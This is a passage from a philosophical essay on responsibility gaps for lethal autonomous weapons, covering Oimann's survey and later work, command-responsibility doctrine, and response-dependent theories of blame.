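Oimann worries that this could mean blaming commanders for their rank alone. She says it is fair to hold a commander responsible only if the commander knew or should have known that an action would lead to a particular bad outcome. When a weapon learns, the environment is chaotic and the enemy adapts, it is very hard to establish how much the commander should have known. Commanders train their human subordinates, but people who will never be on the battlefield largely determine how LAWS behave. This qualifies her earlier point that responsibility passes up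 the chain of command, because it does so fairly only when the superior had some idea of what the subordinate might do.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich answers that commanders do have the relevant control, because they control whether the weapon exposes anyone to a risk of harm. The commander in the hard case could not choose how the munition would classify four particular people, but she could have left it on the ground. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) likewise argues that the commander meets the control condition for moral blame because she could choose whether to activate the weapon.

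The blunt version goes too far, as Wood's claim did, because a commander can be responsible for a launch without being to blame for all its results. Himmelreich is more careful and, in a footnote, limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice whether to deploy the weapon, when only deploying it risks harm. This condition is hard to meet in war. If the commander had sent a patrol up the mountain instead, nervous soldiers might have shot the same villagers, and if she had done nothing, the weapons would have reached the enemy. His argument therefore works best where the army could easily have done without the munition.

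### What the doctrine requires

Courts have had to decide what kind of control makes a superior answerable, and Oimann took up their case law in a second article. Oimann (2023), in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*, asks whether the doctrine's control requirement makes it impossible to apply to LAWS, or whether the idea deserves further exploration. The doctrine generally has three conditions, which Oimann and Salatino summarise:

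1. The superior has actual control over the subordinate.
2. The superior knows, or has reason to know, of the subordinate's criminal acts.
3. The superior fails to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

The case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita shows why these conditions matter. After the Second World War, a military commission sentenced him to death for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. Prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known of them, and he insisted that broken communications had left him unable to control his men. The commission's standard came very close to blaming a commander for his rank because, as Oimann and Salatino explain, it allowed conviction regardless of control or knowledge.

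Later tribunals required *effective control*. IRMCT's *Superior responsibility*, a page in the case-law database of the body that succeeded the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, quotes the Čelebići appeal's definition of it as a "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct, however that control is exercised". Formal authority is neither necessary nor sufficient for effective control, and substantial influence over subordinates is not enough. According to IRMCT's *Indicators of effective control*, there is no definitive list of signs, but judges have considered whether subordinates were undisciplined or ignored orders.

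In the case of the Bosnian officer Enver Hadžihasanović, the appeal judges also refused to infer that he controlled a detachment of foreign fighters from the fact that nobody else had authority over it. Likewise, we cannot conclude that a commander controls an autonomous weapon merely because the programmers and the machine are unsuitable candidates for blame.

Heather Roff thinks the test would clear commanders, because they cannot control the machines. This seems too quick, since the definition leaves open how a superior exercises control. A commander who can confine a munition to one valley, watch it and call it off has considerable ability to prevent harm. In the hard case, much would depend on whether the commander could see, in time to abort the attack, that the munition had picked out the four villagers.

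Other lawyers object to treating a weapon as a subordinate. Alessandra Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) that command responsibility presupposes a relationship between individuals, which involves a different kind of control than one has over a weapon. Thompson Chengeta points out that the doctrine also depends on wrongdoing by the subordinate, and that LAWS cannot act consciously. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) concludes that command responsibility and the other traditional routes to individual liability must evolve, since international criminal law has largely assumed human agents capable of intent, knowledge and control.

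Even if the munition counted as a subordinate under effective control, the doctrine would not cover the hard case. The commander had good evidence that the villagers had left, so she had no reason to know what was about to happen. If the munition had already killed herders on that track and she had sent it back unchanged, she might well meet the second condition, but the case would no longer be hard because she would have been careless.

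Oimann and Salatino think the doctrine has a robust theoretical foundation but raises serious practical concerns, which do not by themselves rule it out. One concern is that superiors may find it easier to escape blame when they delegate to machines, and so delegate too much. They also separate responsibility for deploying a weapon, which commanders seem to have, from responsibility for the outcome. They doubt that responsibility for the outcome can ever pass completely from the machine to the commander, so some "residual" responsibility seems to remain with nobody.

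Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp see no good reason to think that somebody must bear as much blame as a human would have deserved in a similar case. This objection has some force against Oimann in particular, because she argues, when discussing the problem of many hands, that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided up. If so, it is unclear what responsibility could be left over here.

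Oimann ends her survey by setting out what a thorough solution would require. It would recognise the gap fully and not treat it as a merely empirical problem. It would also reflect the growing autonomy of these weapons without treating them as human or exempting everyone involved from all responsibility. A commander's responsibility for deciding to launch the munition might meet that last requirement, but it would not close the gap in her narrow sense.

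## How has the article been used, and what has Oimann argued since?

Some later writers have built on the categories in Oimann's survey, while others cite it only as a guide to the literature. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) build on the categories in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, where they divide the debate into four camps. Pessimists such as Sparrow think the gap is real and cannot be closed, while solutionists think it can be. Trivialisers, including Königs, deny that it is a real concern, and differentialists add distinctions to the debate or try to clarify it from outside.

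Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke divide solutionists into four kinds (technical, human, collective and machine), which match the four kinds of proposal in Oimann's survey. They also credit her with the objection that people who propose technical fixes mistake a moral question for a causal one. But they count Hindriks and Veluwenkamp as technical solutionists, and the objection does not fit those two. They argue that we can treat a harm as an accident if the machine's risk was low enough to tolerate, which is much closer to the accident view than to tracing causes. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke separately reply that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average is still responsible if she commits a moral wrong. That is true, but the employee, unlike the machine, is a moral agent.

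Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke place Oimann among the differentialists. They complain that this camp offers no solution and may even make one harder to reach, by introducing distinctions that a solution might not need. They are right that Oimann offers no solution, since she ends with a list of what one would require. The rest of the complaint seems less fair, because they need much the same distinctions as she does. They begin their own argument by setting aside other kinds of responsibility to focus on accountability, by which they mean being blameworthy or punishable for wrongful actions, and this is close to Oimann's narrow sense of the gap.

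Their own solution starts from the right to act freely, which a society grants people only if they recognise the same freedom in others and can take the blame for violating it. A machine cannot do this, so it has no such right. Whoever uses the machine lends it her own right and is responsible for what it does. In the invented hard case, this would make the commander responsible for the deaths of the four villagers. But if she had gone up the mountain herself, taken every reasonable care and killed them by an honest mistake, her right to act freely would not make her culpable, and it is hard to see why lending that right to a munition should.

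Other writers mention the survey only in passing. Michael Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), an overview for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, lists it in an endnote with other work on automated warfare. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under the leading theories and how much we should attribute according to our robust intuitions. By this definition, a gap can exist even when several people are partly to blame, if their blame falls short of what the harm seems to call for.

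*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a poor distribution of control. Both differ from Oimann's narrow gap, which can remain even when everyone knows who did what. In the hard case, investigators could usefully ask whether the right people had control over how the munition learned, but the answer would not by itself make anyone culpable.

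### Authors in more than one place

Several authors appear under more than one of Oimann's three questions, sometimes with answers that are hard to reconcile. The table combines her survey with her later article on command responsibility, which lists some authors who deny the gap or find the usual arguments for it inadequate.

| Author | Does a gap exist? | Is it a new moral problem? | Can anything close it? |
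|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler | No, someone is always responsible (with Roughley and Sauer) | No, the deaths are accidents | No, though the accident view "explains it away" |
| Simpson and Müller | Doubtful (later article) | No, the deaths are accidents | No, though the accident view "explains it away" |
| Saxon | Not placed | No, armies already tolerate similar gaps | Yes, recordings may help to convict individuals |
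| Nyholm | Doubtful (later article) | Not placed | Yes, humans are responsible as supervisors |

The last question has two answers for the accident view because "gap" is ambiguous. Oimann classes the view as pessimist, meaning that nobody can close the gap, but she also describes it as a solution. In her narrow sense of "gap", the view leaves the gap open because no user is responsible. But it explains away the thought that somebody *ought* to be responsible.

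Nyholm's two places are easier to reconcile. If the people who supervise a military robot are responsible for what it does, we can say either that their responsibility closes the gap or that there never was one. Köhler's two answers are harder to reconcile, because if the deaths are accidents, nobody is responsible for them. He may have changed his mind between the two works, or "responsible" may mean something different in each.

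These overlaps do little harm if we use the survey to look up arguments, but they make it unreliable as a list of camps. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's categories also overlap, since they count Tigard as both a solutionist and a trivialiser.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon sort the proposed solutions more neatly, by how each author treats the usual conditions for responsibility. Himmelreich argues that a human meets the conditions after all. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody meets them and think this is the right result. Champagne and Tonkens would change the conditions with their blank check proposal. On this scheme, the accident view fits in only one category.

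### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann's article with Fabio Tollon, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, appeared online in September 2024 and in print in February 2025. Its subtitle, "Old Wine in New Bottles?", refers to their claim that the debate over responsibility gaps largely repeats an older one about what responsibility is. Oimann's survey had set that older debate aside, but she and Tollon now think the debate over gaps has made so little progress because it has neglected the older one.

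The older argument goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*. Philosophers before Strawson commonly assumed that we should first find out whether a person is responsible, for example by asking whether she could have done otherwise, and only then decide whether to blame her. Strawson, on the usual reading, reversed this order. He started from *reactive attitudes* such as resentment, and held that our practices of holding each other responsible determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon distinguish two views:

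- On a *response-independent* view, it is appropriate to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she is already responsible for it, whatever our practices are. Her control and knowledge typically settle this. Resentment is at best a fairly good guide to the facts.
- On a *response-dependent* view, the reactive attitudes are what responsibility consists in. In its simplest form, someone is responsible for an outcome if and only if people typically hold her responsible for it.

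One obvious problem with the simple form is that toddlers would become blameworthy if most people started to blame them. Defenders usually reply that the response must also be *fitting*, which is different from being understandable. In Oimann and Tollon's example, I mistake a long, brown piece of wood in the water for a snake. My fear is rational, given what I believe, but it isn't fitting, because there is no snake.

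They then look for signs of these views in the work of seven authors. Authors who base responsibility on capacities such as autonomy or control count as response-independent, and those who base it on changing social practices count as response-dependent. This produces three groups:

- **Sparrow and Roff** believe in the gap and hold a response-independent view. Both argue from what people and machines lack. Roff, for example, says that a weapon can act without anyone's direct influence but has no moral autonomy, and that its programmers would have to know to some degree that a wrongful act would occur.
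- **Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich** deny the gap but also hold a response-independent view. Himmelreich says outright that others are justified in holding an agent responsible when she is responsible.
- **Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh** deny the gap and hold a response-dependent view. Tigard cites Strawson and describes responsibility as a "dynamic enterprise". Coeckelbergh stresses that we are responsible *to* other people, and that control and knowledge depend on how a situation appears to those in it.

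Some of these placements are doubtful. Danaher is an odd choice for the group that denies responsibility gaps, since he has argued that we should sometimes welcome them. Oimann and Tollon rely on his 2016 paper, which they read as showing that a retribution gap need not involve a responsibility gap. Their reading of Kraaijeveld is also strained. They cite his claim that we can control our retributive intuitions, but this is control by the person blaming, whereas a response-independent theory is usually concerned with control by the person blamed.

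The method also has a more general weakness, which is that writing about control doesn't show which view an author holds. Oimann and Tollon grant that response-dependent theories use concepts like control too, and only ground them differently.

### The empty fourth position

Someone could in principle believe in the gap and hold a response-dependent view of responsibility, but Oimann and Tollon found nobody who does and consider the combination highly improbable. They reason that a gap is normally a problem about *being* responsible, and that people who see our practices as flexible will expect those practices to adapt.

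The combination seems more plausible than that. Our practices already include excuses, and we usually stop resenting people once we learn that they took care and could not have known what would happen. In the hard case, the villagers' families might want to blame the commander, then find after learning the facts that blame does not fit her. It would not fit the munition either, if blame is only fitting towards something that can understand it. A response-dependent theorist could reasonably call this a gap. To deny the gap, the theorist would have to say that our practices both will and should change.

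The classification is more useful for explaining why some of these authors argue past each other. Sparrow and Himmelreich can argue about whether a commander has enough control because they agree that control matters. Sparrow and Tigard have less to discuss, since Sparrow thinks the gap is about missing capacities and Tigard thinks it is about how we respond to one another. Tigard and Himmelreich agree that there is no gap but give unrelated reasons. Oimann and Tollon suggest these two might find common ground in the work of Michael McKenna, who compares responsibility to a conversation and treats neither being responsible nor holding someone responsible as more basic.

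Oimann and Tollon go too far in concluding that the problem "lies not in any advanced technology" but in how we think about responsibility. In the survey, Oimann traces the problem to the weapons' autonomy, and she and Tollon also ask for studies of particular systems, because what a system can do may greatly affect who is responsible. A safer conclusion is that technology produces the hard cases and our concept of responsibility determines whether to call them gaps.

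### When people blame robots

A growing number of psychological studies find that people are willing to blame robots, and Oimann and Tollon think this is awkward for all seven authors. Sparrow and Roff need to explain why these reactions should not count, or else revise their conditions for responsibility. Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich need an argument for blaming only humans and not the robot. Tigard has the hardest task, because if reactive attitudes constitute responsibility and people have them towards robots, consistency seems to require him to consider blaming robots.

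The awkwardness is easy to overstate. A response-independent theorist can say that people who blame robots are mistaken, much as people are when they curse a car that won't start. Tigard has already considered sanctions for machines, as Oimann and Tollon acknowledge in a note. He could also say that blaming a robot is unfitting, like fearing the piece of wood, but he would then have to explain why. The natural explanation is that the robot cannot understand what it did. Understanding is a capacity, so in this case the two views might give much the same answer for much the same reason.

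The experiments also raise the question of whose responses should count. Oimann and Salatino report further results from Kneer and Christen's study of Sparrow's example. Japanese participants held a commander equally responsible whether the commander had sent an autonomous weapon or a human pilot, while German and American participants held the commander more responsible for sending the weapon. Yet participants consistently held the commander who sent the weapon less responsible than a human pilot who had committed the same crime. In their judgement, replacing the pilot with a machine does not transfer all of the pilot's responsibility to the commander.

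Commanders may feel differently. Psychologists can measure a person's sense of being the author of an action by asking her to estimate the time between the action and its effect, which seems shorter to people who acted than to people who were passively moved. Oimann and Salatino report that this sense of agency weakens in hierarchies, both for people who give orders and for people who carry them out. Defenders of a response-dependent theory must therefore explain whether the onlookers' judgement or the commander's experience matters, and why, while defenders of a response-independent theory can treat both only as evidence about psychology.

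### The Cambridge chapter

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook edited by Nathalie Smuha, takes a firmer position. It argues that AI need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Oimann seems to have written it with Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher at KU Leuven, since the chapter draws partly on his earlier work, and Oimann and Tollon credit the pair with a distinction that it makes in very similar words. Lauwaert was also one of three supervisors of her thesis, *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare* (2025), for which the Royal Military Academy and KU Leuven awarded her a doctorate on 9 January 2025.

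According to the chapter, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she helped to cause it, weighed the options and decided for herself, and had the relevant knowledge or should have had it. Matthias and Sparrow also require that she keep control of events once they are under way. The chapter rejects this requirement with the example of a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew the risk and chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon likewise knows that it may kill civilians, even if she cannot know when or where.

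The example shows that someone can be responsible for harm without having control when it happens. But we blame this driver largely because it seems reckless for her to drive at all. If her doctors had declared her safe to drive after ten years without a seizure, we would be much less sure that she was to blame. The commander in the hard case took due care, so she is more like that second driver. The chapter's principle that people who take risks accept responsibility for them would also cover every ordinary motorist, since they all know that cars sometimes hit cyclists.

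In her survey, Oimann required that the commander knew or should have known that an action would cause a *particular* bad outcome. Under the chapter's standard, it is enough that the commander could foresee the *kind* of accident. This difference could decide the hard case, where everyone knew that the munition sometimes made mistakes but nobody expected this one. According to the chapter, there may still be a gap when the consequences are unforeseeable.

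The two works also differ on the problem of many hands. Oimann's survey calls it essentially normative, whereas *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats it as a problem of knowledge. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the design was poor. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what, and to what degree.

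The philosopher Philip Pettit describes the same disaster differently in a passage Da Silva quotes. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individuals who were seriously enough at fault. If that is right, more information about the crew would not have helped. The survey's account then fits better, because we could blame the company without finding an equally guilty person inside it. The chapter's account suits cases where the individual faults do add up but investigators struggle to separate them.

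### Would the victims lose anything?

The chapter then discusses what we would lose if there were a gap after all. It covers two reasons for holding people responsible. One is to prevent the harm from happening again, but repairing the system may be enough for that. If a hiring program ignores every letter from a woman, an engineer may be able to fix the fault even if there is no one to punish.

The other reason is respect, since punishing a wrongdoer can affirm that the victim mattered. The chapter's reply is that a funeral can do this too. But a funeral honours a murder victim in the same way as someone who died of old age, so it does not convey that the death was a *wrong*. On the chapter's own account, conveying this is the purpose of punishment. The reply is stronger in the hard case, where nobody committed a wrong, because there may then be nothing for punishment to condemn. It is also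 in tension with the survey, where Oimann insisted that a thorough solution must make retribution possible.

Victims may also need to understand what happened to them. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use the term *hermeneutic harm* for the emotional and psychological pain of being unable for a long time to make sense of an event in one's life. It usually adds to an earlier harm. They quote Babalwa Mhlauli, who told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about her father's murder: "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

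Rebera and colleagues argue that AI makes hermeneutic harm more likely even when a system works as intended. An explanation may help but may not be enough. In the hard case, the army could tell the families exactly how the munition classified the four villagers, and the families might still be unable to understand how their relatives could die this way without anyone having done wrong. Naming a responsible person might help them come to terms with the deaths, but would not guarantee it.
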